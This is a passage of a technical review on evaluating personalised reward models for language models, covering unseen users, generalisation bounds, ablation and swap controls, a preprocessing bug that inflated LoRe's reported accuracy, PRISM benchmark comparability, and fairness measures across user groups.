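Cai and colleagues required at least six conversations per person, which excluded 109 of the 1,396 PRISM participants who had talked to a model, or about 8%. Such filters are convenient because data from people with very few pairs is hard to split and score. But they also remove the users for whom personalisation is most likely to fail, because they have the fewest pairs to learn from.

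Cutting down an active user's data, as in the TL;DR experiment, shows how a method performs with few pairs, but not how it performs for the kind of person who gives few pairs. That person may be in a hurry, less interested in the task or uncomfortable with the software, and may want different answers from the enthusiasts who supply most of the data.

Evaluators can include these people by adapting the model to whatever data each person supplied and reporting the group's results separately. Two or three test pairs are too few to learn much about one person, but 109 people with three pairs each provide 327 pairs, which is enough to detect a large loss but not a difference of one or two points.

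### Newcomers in PersonalLLM

Dong and colleagues tested how well methods handle new users by giving them 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each new simulated user in PersonalLLM. They compared GPO, the meta-learning method that predicts a user's remaining preferences from a few examples, with two simpler approaches. One used the reward model of the existing user whose preferences were most similar to the new user's. The other fine-tuned the shared model for one pass on the new user's pairs.

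GPO clearly beat both the shared model and the method of copying the most similar user. With between 30 and 300 pairs, it approached the accuracy of individual reward models trained on a user's full data, around 100,000 pairs. Copying the most similar user was only marginally better than using the shared model. The dataset may partly explain this small gain, because its users are eight very different reward models and even the most similar one could be a poor match. A service with millions of users might find a much closer match.

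The results also show that accuracy on known users is a poor guide to choosing a method. On users in the PersonalLLM training data, individual reward models and learned user embeddings had beaten GPO by a wide margin. Neither has a built-in way to handle a new user who has only a few preference pairs, so Dong and colleagues had to devise the two simpler approaches.

GPO's success has not carried over to real people so far. On unseen PRISM users, Cai and colleagues measured 64.2% accuracy for both GPO and the shared model. PRISM differs from PersonalLLM in at least two relevant ways. Its users are inconsistent, and they supply fewer pairs. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons in total, while the smallest amount in the PersonalLLM test was 30 pairs. It is unclear from this comparison which difference is responsible.

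### Which training users help newcomers

A model can adapt to new people only if its shared parts capture the ways in which people differ, and it has to learn these from the seen users. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a model's average loss in training can stray from its average loss over the whole population. For m raters who each judge n pairs, the following holds for any fixed model with probability at least 1 − δ:

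difference ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

The loss lies between 0 and 1. W is how much the loss varies between pairs for the same rater, on average, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. Adding more pairs per rater shrinks only the W term, while adding more raters shrinks the whole bound towards zero.

Suppose that W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Sixty raters with 100 pairs each give a bound of 0.062. Collecting ten times as many pairs from the same 60 people lowers it only to 0.061, whereas spreading the original 6,000 pairs over 600 people lowers it to 0.015. For a fixed number of pairs, the bound is smallest when every pair comes from a different rater, but a personalised model needs several choices from the same person to learn which preferences occur together. The same arithmetic applies to testing, so adding unseen users makes the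 estimate of average accuracy more certain than adding test pairs for each user does.

The experiments are consistent with the bound. As Barreto and colleagues increased the number of raters from 20 to 100, accuracy on new raters rose, even though error on the training raters tended to rise. They kept the number of pairs per rater roughly constant, so the larger groups also supplied more data in total.

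The records also have to show which choices came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues tested this with the shared model, which had learned from the same raters without distinguishing them. They refitted only its last layer to ten pairs from each new user. Its accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without adaptation and well below the reward-feature model's 70.5%. The shared model's features seem to have captured what raters agreed on but not how they differed.

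In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks what kind of variety among users is needed. The analysis assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, as in the basis-reward methods. The system serves a fixed set of users, refits its model after every choice and favours the responses that currently score highest, without deliberate experimentation. Regret is the reward a user loses when the top-ranked response is not the best one. Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, so serious mistakes eventually become very rare.

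Users are "diverse enough" if their choices can expose every error in the shared features that leads to wrong recommendations. Formally, for any alternative model with such errors, g(x, y), and nearly the right weights for every user, the average of (w_u · g(x, y))² over users, prompts and responses must stay above some fixed positive number, where w_u is user u's list of weights. It is sufficient for the users' weights to span the feature space, which requires at least as many users as features.

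Suppose the two shared features are detail and warmth, and every user weights them equally, some at 1 and 1 and others at 2 and 2. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two features, so adding a thousand more such users would not help to separate detail from warmth, but adding one user with weights of 1 and −1 would. Many people from many countries can therefore be less informative than a few who weight the features in different proportions.

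The theorem covers only users who are present from the start, so applying it to newcomers is an inference, though a natural one. In the example, a model could serve all the existing users perfectly without separating detail from warmth, and would then fail a newcomer who likes detail but dislikes warmth. If the seen users' weights span every direction, this problem should not arise, and fitting a newcomer's weights should be enough, provided that the shared features cover what the newcomer cares about.

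Kang also describes diversity as necessary, and proves that without it regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. This half of the result is less secure. An error that does not show up in any existing user's choices leaves all their scores unchanged, so it cannot cause a wrong recommendation for any of them. Because the theorem assumes a compact set of possible models (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its limits), the same seems to hold for errors that barely show up. The case in which diversity fails may therefore never arise under the theorem's assumptions.

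Other demanding assumptions are that users choose according to fixed rewards, that the learner always finds the best-fitting model, and that each user's favourite response beats the runner-up by a minimum margin on essentially every prompt. But real users are often nearly indifferent between two good answers. Kang defends the margin by arguing that such close comparisons are unreliable anyway.

A limit on total regret also does not guarantee fast learning. Kang simulated ten users with ten features, who satisfied the diversity condition, and ran the system for 400,000 choices at each of three settings. Mistakes became rare early, but the last one came after about 103,000 choices in the best run, or roughly 10,000 per user, and after about 380,000 in the worst.

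## Whether the gains come from modelling the individual

A personalised reward model can do better on unseen users without learning anything about them individually. Such models usually start from an off-the-shelf reward model and then train on a new dataset, where they also learn what most participants like. These shared tastes differ between datasets. *PRISM-X* (2026), which fine-tuned models on PRISM and then re-recruited PRISM participants, cites a finding that Reddit users prefer informal writing while PRISM participants dislike it. A model that learned this dislike would improve on PRISM even if it scored responses the same way for every participant.

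Training on the right dataset can raise scores substantially, even without personalisation. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted one set of shared preferences to PRISM and another to *Community Alignment*, then tested both on held-out pairs from *Community Alignment*. The preferences fitted to *Community Alignment* scored 70.5%, almost seven points more than an off-the-shelf reward model, which scored 63.6%. The preferences fitted to PRISM scored 59.8%.

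### Four controls

The most important control is a shared model trained on the same data with the same backbone. The backbone is the pretrained network that turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score. If the personalised model has a newer backbone or was tuned more carefully, the comparison also measures those advantages.

Another control removes the personal information after training and tests the method again. Researchers delete the personal correction if the method adds one to a shared score, or leave out the user description if the method puts one in the prompt. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) applied this control to SynthesizeMe, which writes a persona for each user. When picking the best of 64 candidate texts for users of Amazon, Yelp and Google, SynthesizeMe did no better with the persona than without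 it. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), general reward models performed worse when user profiles were added directly to their input.

A swap test gives the model another user's parameters or past choices. If Ben's parameters predict Ana's choices as well as her own do, the model has learned nothing specific to Ana. A variant reverses all of a user's choices, which creates an imaginary person with the opposite tastes. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applied this variant to VPL, which infers a hidden vector for each user. On a simple dataset about pets, a VPL model built on Llama 3.2 3B reversed the sign of the vector's mean, as it should. One built on the larger Llama 3.1 8B produced the same vector for the original and reversed choices, so it had become a shared model. This can happen because the reward model also receives the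 prompt and response, and can predict most choices from those alone.

Finally, researchers can plant a preference in the data and check whether the method recovers it. Without this check, finding no gain could mean either that users hardly differ or that the method cannot detect their differences.

Zeroing and swapping can both exaggerate the value of personal information. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) showed this on a different task, in which a language model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user.

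| History given to the model | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

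A model trained with users' histories comes to rely on them, so removing them at test time makes it perform worse than a model trained without them. Giving it a random user's history is worse still, because that history is about the wrong topics. Romanova and colleagues found that category labels alone, without the articles' text, reproduced 86% of the gap between a user's own history and a random user's. For users whose data was not in training, using their own history instead of a similar user's improved the result by only 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

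The same problem can affect reward models that take a user's past choices as input, since those choices are also about particular topics. So a large drop in performance after zeroing or swapping the user information is weak evidence of personalisation, but no drop is fairly strong evidence that the model isn't using information about the individual.

### What MRM adds to a shared model

Cai and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on real people. These are their results for unseen PRISM users, averaged over 20 random divisions of users:

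| Model | Accuracy | Difference from shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf Skywork V1 | 59.5% | −4.7 points |
| Off-the-shelf Skywork V2 | 60.1% | −4.1 points |
| Shared model | 64.2% | – |
| PAL | 61.4% | −2.8 points |
| LoRe | 63.1% | −1.1 points |
| SynthesizeMe, prompted | 63.4% | −0.8 points |
| VPL | 64.0% | −0.2 points |
| GPO | 64.2% | 0.0 points |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | +0.3 points |
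| MRM, Skywork V1 backbone | 64.9% | +0.7 points |
| MRM, Skywork V2 backbone | 65.2% | +1.0 points |

MRM scores 5.4 points higher than the off-the-shelf model it was built on. The shared model gets 4.7 of those points without any information about individuals.

The shared model almost certainly used Skywork V1 as its backbone, because Cai and colleagues write that most methods used the same embeddings and cite V1 as the source. They report no shared model on V2, so the personalised model's 65.2% on V2 has no proper baseline. The like-for-like comparison is between the shared model's 64.2% and the personalised model's 64.9%, a gain of about one correct prediction in every 140 pairs. They mark only the V2 results as significantly better than the best competing method, but the competing methods used older backbones.

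It is also unclear how much of the 0.7 points comes from adapting to individuals. MRM is trained differently from the shared model, with extra weight on users whose choices are hard to predict. Without that weighting, its accuracy was 64.5%. Cai and colleagues also varied the number of basis rewards. With only one, a user's weight multiplies every score by the same number, so every user with a positive weight gets the same ranking. But adding a second basis reward improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference.

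The published settings also allow little adaptation. On PRISM, MRM takes one step per user with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, which changes each weight by about 0.001. This would change very few rankings unless the starting weights are also tiny. But MRM's accuracy rose as users supplied more pairs, which suggests that adaptation has some effect. Testing MRM with its starting weights, or with weights adapted to a different user, would help show whether the gains come from adapting to the individual, but the paper's ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) include neither.

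### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, reward basis decomposition (RBD), to make this kind of test easy. It is a basis-reward method in which each user's weights are the sum of a population part and a personal part:

r(x, y, u) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the response's embedding, V contains the basis rewards, w̄ is the weights all users share, and δ_u is user u's departure from those weights. The product Vw̄ is the population direction, which acts as a shared reward model. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves only this shared model.

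The main experiment used 200 English-speaking users from *Community Alignment*, with a median of 225 pairs each. The off-the-shelf model scored 64.0% on held-out pairs, and RBD scored about 3 points more. Removing all the personal terms lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their training penalty on large personal terms had suppressed a real effect, but removing the penalty made no difference.

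They then fitted the model to 140 users and adapted it to the other 60 by changing only the personal part. On these unseen users, the off-the-shelf model scored 63.8% and the population direction 66.6%.

| Adaptation pairs | Accuracy after adaptation | Difference from population direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 points (± 1.3) |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 points (± 1.0) |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 points (± 0.4) |
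| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 points (± 0.3) |

Adaptation never beat the population direction. But researchers who compared the adapted model only with the off-the-shelf one would have found a gain of 1.6 to 2.5 points, and might have credited it to personalisation.

The swap led to the same conclusion, since on both PRISM and *Community Alignment* a user's own direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen user's. On 60 simulated users with built-in differences, the user's own direction did 40 points better, so the method can find strong individual preferences when they exist.

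Eldagla and colleagues also planted a preference in PRISM itself. For each real pair of responses, they took the difference between the two embeddings, removed its component along one chosen direction, and added an artificial signal along that direction. Half the users favoured the direction and the other half favoured its opposite. With 15 pairs per user, RBD's accuracy was 0.54 without a signal and 0.83 with a signal half as long as the typical difference between two responses. With that same signal, a direction fitted to each user scored 0.88, while a single direction fitted to all users scored 0.57.

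This shows that 15 pairs per person can be enough to learn a preference, but the planted preference was very easy to find. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. If differences between responses were spread evenly across them, a typical difference would extend along any one direction by only about 1/64 of its length, so the planted signal was about 32 times stronger. The only other strength reported was eight times stronger still. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that RBD missed a strong, simple division between users, but RBD could still have missed weaker or more complicated differences.

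### The formatting error in LoRe

These results conflict with the original evaluation of LoRe, another basis-reward method. Bose and colleagues reported an accuracy of 71.0% on unseen PRISM users, against 61.0% for a shared model, although each unseen user supplied fewer than four examples on average. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found an error in how it prepared the data:

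1. The code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a list in the programming language Python.
2. When it formatted the responses for the backbone, it printed the list's punctuation too. The chosen response might read: Paris is lovely in spring. The rejected one would read: ['Paris is crowded in spring.'].
3. The brackets and quotation marks left a consistent trace in the embeddings of rejected responses.
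4. Training found that trace, and all the basis rewards converged on the one direction that detected it.
5. The held-out pairs had gone through the same code, so the trace identified the rejected response there as well. Held-out accuracy was about 0.98.

After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the off-the-shelf model. They also removed 151 turns that had no rejected response, because the original code had embedded each missing response as a pair of empty brackets.

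The 0.98 comes from this rerun, not from the original paper. In private correspondence, the LoRe team said the same preprocessing problem caused the discrepancy in their published figures. The exact connection is still unclear, because a model that could use the brackets should have scored far more than 71%, and so should the shared baseline if it used the same files. Cai and colleagues' figure of 63.1% for LoRe is further evidence that the original result was too high.

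A held-out split can reveal that a model has memorised particular pairs, but not that it relies on a clue present in every pair. Testing on new people doesn't reveal this either, because their data goes through the same code. Formatting all the responses before attaching the labels would have prevented this error. Several checks could also have caught it. An accuracy of 98% is well above the roughly 90% that Dong and colleagues consider plausible for human consistency. Swapping users' parameters would have barely changed the accuracy, since all the basis rewards detected the same punctuation. Researchers can also test superficial clues directly. In *Community Alignment*, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted only 50.8% of choices, so length was not a useful shortcut.

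The released code contained a second error. The code was supposed to keep the basis rewards close to the off-the-shelf model's scoring direction, but it loaded the model without its scoring layer and used part of an unrelated internal layer instead. Any comparison with the off-the-shelf model that relied on this code would have used the wrong baseline.

### Better predicted ratings with the same rankings

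A method can learn something real about individuals and still leave pairwise accuracy unchanged. PRISM participants used the 1–100 rating slider differently. Some gave high ratings to almost everything, while others spread their ratings widely. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by converting a shared model's score into a predicted rating for each rater:

predicted rating = slope × score + offset

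Each rater has their own slope and offset. Estimates from only a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each estimate towards the population average. It gives the rater's own estimate a weight of τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 20 and the estimate from a rater's few ratings is 30. If τ² is 4 and V is 6, the rater's own estimate gets a weight of 0.4, so PEBS uses a slope of 24. With more ratings, V shrinks and the rater's own estimate gets more weight.

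On held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, the correction cut the root mean squared error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the slider, or by 8.58%, compared with using one slope and offset for everybody. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for the rest. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34%.

It had to stay the same. Suppose the shared model scores A at 2 and B at 1. Ana's slope is 10 and her offset 60, so her predicted ratings are 80 and 70. Ben's slope is 30 and his offset 10, so his are 70 and 40. These are quite different predictions, but A is ahead in both cases. As with any change of scale, the offset cancels out and a positive slope cannot change which response is ahead. If Ben actually prefers B, no correction of this kind will show it. For the same reason, PEBS cannot change which response best-of-n selects for a user. (One participant's slope was slightly negative,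 which could have reversed some predictions, but the measured accuracy was still identical.)

Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Raj found that the offsets improved predictions even when the reward scores were shuffled and so carried no information about the response. PEBS mainly estimates how generously each person rates, which takes little data. Demographic attributes barely predict this generosity. PEBS did worse than the population average with about three ratings per person, but better with five or more.

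Rescaling could still be useful when developers train a policy, because training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. But a lower rating error alone does not show that a model can predict which responses a user prefers.

### Why PRISM accuracies from different papers are not comparable

Tests built from PRISM differ in which people they include, how they turn ratings into pairs, and whether they keep pairs with nearly equal ratings. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested P-GenRM on a version by Ryan and colleagues. It has 720 users and includes every possible pair from each turn, except pairs whose responses differ in quality by less than 10%. *EXACT* (2026), which steers a language model with a list of weighted attributes for each user, drew samples of ten users with between 20 and 100 pairs each. By that paper's count, PRISM averages about 19.5 comparisons per user,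 so the minimum of 20 leaves out many people.

| Study | Who supplied the test pairs | Type of model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 643 unseen people with at least six conversations | shared | 61.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | unseen half of 1,287 people, chosen by the same rule | shared | 64.2% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 1,029 people seen in training | shared (population direction) | 63.3% |
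| Raj | 278 unseen people | shared | 64.0% |
| Raj | 1,394 people, most of them seen in training | the same shared model | 68.3% |
| *EXACT* | samples of ten people with 20–100 pairs | separate model for each user | 50–59%, depending on the base model |

The two results from Raj come from the same model but differ by 4.3 points, which is six times MRM's like-for-like gain. Much of this difference may arise because most people in the larger group had also supplied training data.

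Removing pairs with nearly equal ratings can have a similar effect. Suppose these close pairs make up a third of the test set, and a model is right on 52% of them and 70% of the rest. Its accuracy is 64% on the full set and 70% once the close pairs are removed. A personalised model that scores 68% on a filtered test may therefore be worse than a shared model that scores 64% on an unfiltered one. Only a comparison of the two models on the same people and pairs is informative, and even that can depend on the filter, because people choose least consistently between similar responses.

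### Where gains appear, and what a null result can miss

Personalisation has produced clear gains on simulated users. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, with 1,000 unseen users who supplied nine pairs each. LoRe scored 93.3% against the shared model's 86.4% when users differed most, and 96.1% against 93.1% when their tastes were nearly uniform. The gain was larger when users differed more, as one would expect if it came from personalisation.

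There are also gains for real people on Reddit TL;DR, where each unseen annotator supplied 50 adaptation pairs. Their size depends heavily on the shared baseline. Two teams tested LoRe on this dataset with the same number of annotators and the same amounts of training data:

| Study | Pairs per seen user | Shared model | LoRe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 100 | 60.0% | 66.2% | 6.2 points |
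| Bose and colleagues | 150 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 points |
| Cai and colleagues | 100 | 67.8% | 68.6% | 0.8 points |
| Cai and colleagues | 150 | 68.2% | 68.8% | 0.6 points |

In the first study, 50% more training data raised the shared model by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5, so a shared model could also learn most of what gave LoRe its early lead. In the second study, the shared model was already better than LoRe was in the first, and little of the gain remained. MRM did better, beating the shared model by 1.2 and 1.3 points with the older backbone. This was more than its gain on PRISM, plausibly because each annotator gave more feedback.

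Even if a personalised model does no better than a shared one, the data may still contain individual preferences that another method could learn. In the PersonalLLM test with the most varied users, VPL scored 86.5% on unseen users, almost the same as the shared model, but LoRe beat the shared model by nearly seven points on the same users.

Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as limits on what RBD can recover from the available data with the chosen representation, not as proof that individual preferences are absent. The representation is a real concern because RBD, LoRe and MRM all used embeddings from Skywork reward models, which were trained to predict preferences in general and may have discarded details that matter to only a few people. Planting a preference cannot test for this loss, because the researchers added the signal directly to the embeddings. However,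 some evidence suggests that the embeddings are not the problem. The fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe uses a general language model that reads the text itself, and it gained only 0.3 points on PRISM.

Scarce data is a likely explanation for PRISM but a weaker one for *Community Alignment*, where RBD's personal terms brought no gain even for the 37 users with at least 250 pairs each. But 37 users is a small sample, and 250 pairs represent only about 83 choices because each choice yields three pairs.

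## Measuring how gains are spread across users and groups

An average gain can hide losses for some users, whatever its size. Suppose that a test covers 100 unseen users, 90 with common preferences and 10 with rare ones, and produces these invented results:

| Model | 90 majority users | 10 minority users | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 70% | 50% | 68.0% |
| Personalised A | 74% | 46% | 71.2% |
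| Personalised B | 71% | 62% | 70.1% |

Model A ranks first by average accuracy, but for the minority it is four points less accurate than the shared model and worse than random guessing. Model B is more accurate than the shared model for both groups, and its average is only 1.1 points below A's.

### Averages, gains and worst cases

There are three ways to average accuracy. Let a_u be user u's accuracy, n_u the number of test pairs from that user, and A_g the average of a_u over the users in group g. With U users and G groups:

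average over pairs = Σ n_u a_u / Σ n_u

average over users = (1/U) Σ a_u

average over groups = (1/G) Σ A_g

The first two differ when some users supply more pairs than others. If each majority user in the example has 20 test pairs and each minority user has 10, the minority's weight in the average over pairs is about 5%, and A's lead over B grows from 1.1 to 2.0 points. The average over groups gives the ten minority users as much weight as the other 90. It is 60% for both the shared model and A, so it doesn't show that A scores four points lower than the shared model for one group and four points higher for the other.

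A group's gain is A_g under the personalised model minus A_g under the shared model. Model A's gains are +4 for the majority and −4 for the minority, and Model B's are +1 and +12. A group's gain is the most direct evidence of harm to that group, but it is an average over its members. Model B's 12-point gain for the minority could mean that five people gained 34 points and five lost 10.

Worst-group accuracy is the smallest A_g, here 50%, 46% and 62% for the three models. It leaves out accuracy in every other group. A model with 51% accuracy for all 100 users would beat the shared model on this measure, although 90 of them would lose 19 percentage points.

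The accuracy of the worst-served 10% is the average of a_u over the tenth of users with the lowest values, so it needs no group labels. If everyone in the example has exactly their group's accuracy, the worst tenth are the minority users and the figures are the same as for the worst group. In real data, the worst tenth may be different users under each model. Suppose a new model raises the ten minority users from 50% to 70% and lowers ten majority users from 70% to 52%. The measure rises by two points, from 50% to 52%, even though ten users have each lost 18 points.

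### Measures of spread

Zhao and colleagues use three measures of how unequal users' accuracies are. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of users' accuracies divided by their mean, ā:

CV = √[(1/U) Σ (a_u − ā)²] / ā

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, adds up the differences between all pairs of users:

Gini = Σ_u Σ_v |a_u − a_v| / (2U²ā)

Both are zero when everyone has the same accuracy. The third measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to users' accuracies against their support rates, s_u:

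slope = Σ (s_u − s̄)(a_u − ā) / Σ (s_u − s̄)²

A positive slope means the model serves people with common preferences better than people with rare ones. Zhao and colleagues define the support rate differently for their two simulated datasets. In PersonalLLM, a user's support rate is the share of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over the user's pairs. In DSP, it is the share of users with the same assigned preference type. By the DSP definition, the support rates in the example are 0.9 and 0.1.

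The table below adds a third personalised model, C, with accuracies of 60% for the majority and 49% for the minority.

| Measure | Shared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over pairs | 68.9% | 72.5% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| Average over users | 68.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 58.9% |
| Average over groups | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Gain, majority | – | +4 | +1 | −10 |
| Gain, minority | – | −4 | +12 | −1 |
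| Worst group, and worst tenth | 50% | 46% | 62% | 49% |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.088 | 0.118 | 0.039 | 0.056 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Slope on support rate | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Model C is worse than the shared model for everybody, yet it looks fairer on all three measures of spread. A model that guessed at random on every pair would be perfectly equal, with an expected accuracy of 50% for everyone. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy and fairness measures must be read together.

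The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient also don't depend on which users have the lowest accuracy. If a new model lowered Ana's accuracy from 80% to 50% and raised Ben's from 50% to 80%, neither measure would change. Because both divide by the mean, they also fall when everyone's accuracy rises by the same number of points. Raising the shared model's accuracies to 80% and 60% would cut the coefficient of variation from 0.088 to 0.077 without narrowing the gap.

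The slope misses differences between people with the same support rate. Under model B, half of the minority could have 90% accuracy and the other half 34%, and the slope would still be 0.11. The slope also depends on how support is defined, so slopes from PersonalLLM and DSP are not comparable.

### Rival ideas of a fair result

Equal accuracy across groups is the simplest criterion, and it is appealing because a lasting gap means the product works less well for some people. However, a system can meet it by making the better-served group worse off, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that many fairness methods level down because they measure only gaps between groups, and that levelling down is rarely justifiable when accuracy is valuable in itself.

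Groups may also differ in how predictable they are. If one group's members follow their own taste in 95% of choices and another's in 75%, even a perfect model would be 95% accurate for the first group and 75% accurate for the second. Equalising the two would mean lowering the first group's accuracy by 20 points. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the more general point that, even on representative data, equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness if the data reflect real disparities between groups.

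Equal gain is based on viewing personalisation as an exchange, in which users who supply similar amounts of data and effort should get similar improvements. But equal gains leave any existing gap in place, and in the example this criterion favours the wrong model. A's two changes are 8 points apart and B's are 11 apart, so A is closer to equal gain, even though one of its changes is a loss.

A third criterion, the aim of MaxMin-RLHF, is to make the worst-off group's accuracy as high as possible. The argument for it is that an improvement matters more to people who are badly served. B is the best choice by this criterion, but a large loss for 90 people would also be justified by a tiny gain for the other ten. If the worst-off group's preferences are simply inconsistent, much of the effort will be wasted. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum acceptable rate for every group.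 Only B would meet a minimum of 60%, and nobody would have to lose accuracy just to make the groups equal.

The last criterion is that no group should be worse off than under the shared model. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) develops this criterion for medical models that use attributes such as age and sex. Each group should do at least as well with its personalised predictions as with a generic model, and at least as well as it would with the predictions meant for any other group. The second condition is a group version of the swap test.

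In one example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell by 11.3 percentage points for women under 30, but rose by 2.8 points for men under 30 and 2.6 points for women over 60. These increases amount to about one extra mistake among 49 men and three among 123 women. The figures come from the training data, though the researchers report the same effects on test data.

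They mainly argue that such harm is avoidable, because a developer can always give the group the generic model's predictions. Developers of personalised reward models can likewise fall back on the shared model. Zhao and colleagues adopt a similar standard, the Pareto improvement, in which no group loses and at least one gains. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) judge a personalised model by its smallest group gain, which is −4 for model A and +1 for model B.

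This criterion allows inequality to grow. A model with accuracies of 90% for one group and 50% for another would pass, even if the gap had doubled from 20 points to 40. The criterion also protects only the groups that evaluators think to check. Still, it best fits the question of whether personalisation leaves some groups worse off, and evaluators can add a minimum accuracy where the shared model already serves a group badly.

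### How chance creates badly served users

Some users will look badly served even if a model serves everyone equally well. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, and each user has 15 test pairs. On average, the model will get 9.75 of a user's pairs right, with a standard deviation of 1.85, so some users will have 12 correct predictions and others only six. If an evaluator ranks the users by these results, the lowest tenth will have an average accuracy of about 43%.

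Cai and colleagues report 37.9% accuracy for the worst tenth of unseen PRISM users under MRM. Earlier methods did worse, and they take those methods' below-chance accuracies as a sign that the methods struggle with unusual users. Each person had about six conversations on average, half of them for testing. The paper doesn't give the number of test pairs, so 15 per person is an assumption. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, so ten may be closer. The last two rows of this table are illustrative calculations for users who all have a true accuracy of 65%.

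| Result | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRM, unseen PRISM users | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| MRM without reweighting | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| Chance alone, 10 test pairs each | 37.4% | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| Chance alone, 15 test pairs each | 42.8% | 47.6% | 55.3% |

With ten pairs each, chance alone reproduces all three MRM figures to within half a point. This does not prove that MRM serves everyone equally well. But its worst-user figures are not evidence of a badly served minority either, unless the number of test pairs was well above ten. (In real data, users have different numbers of pairs, and pairs from the same conversation are related. Both tend to widen the spread further.)

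The same problem can distort comparisons between methods. The fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe had the lowest accuracy on the hardest users, which Cai and colleagues attribute to instability. But to save computation, they tested it on only a quarter of each user's test pairs. If that left four pairs per user, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would average about 21% accuracy by chance, even if the true accuracy were 65% for every user.

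### MRM's extra weight on hard users

MRM includes a training objective meant to help people whose choices are hard to predict. In each training step, it adapts the model to a small batch of users and measures the loss L on other pairs from each of them. It then multiplies each user's loss by a weight:

weight = sigmoid((L − τ) / γ)

The threshold τ separates the hardest users in the batch from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments, each batch has two users, one of whom counts as hard, and γ is 0.5. If the two losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold is halfway between them, the weights are about 0.6 and 0.4, so the harder user counts about one and a half times as much as the other.

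A user's loss can be high because their tastes are unusual or because they choose inconsistently. If they choose inconsistently, giving them extra weight does little to improve the model. The published formula also sums the loss over a user's pairs, so a user could count as hard just for having many pairs.

The evidence that reweighting helps hard users in particular is weak. Reweighting raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst tenth of unseen users, 0.4 points for the worst fifth and 0.4 points for everyone. The 0.3-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the worst-tenth figure across divisions of users, which is 0.8 to 0.9 points. Removing meta-learning from MRM also affected the worst tenth about as much as users overall, lowering accuracy by 1.8 points for both.

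In tests with larger batches, concentrating on the hardest 10% of users gave lower accuracy than concentrating on the hardest 20% or 50%, even for the worst-served users.

### Confidence intervals that respect users

A user's test pairs are not independent evidence about a model, because a model that misses someone's unusual taste will get many of that person's pairs wrong. Treating 200 users with 15 pairs each as 3,000 separate observations makes a result look too certain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on language model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On one test, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small.

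A cluster bootstrap avoids this error by resampling whole people:

1. Draw as many users as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the pairs of each user drawn.
2. Calculate the personalisation gain in this new sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

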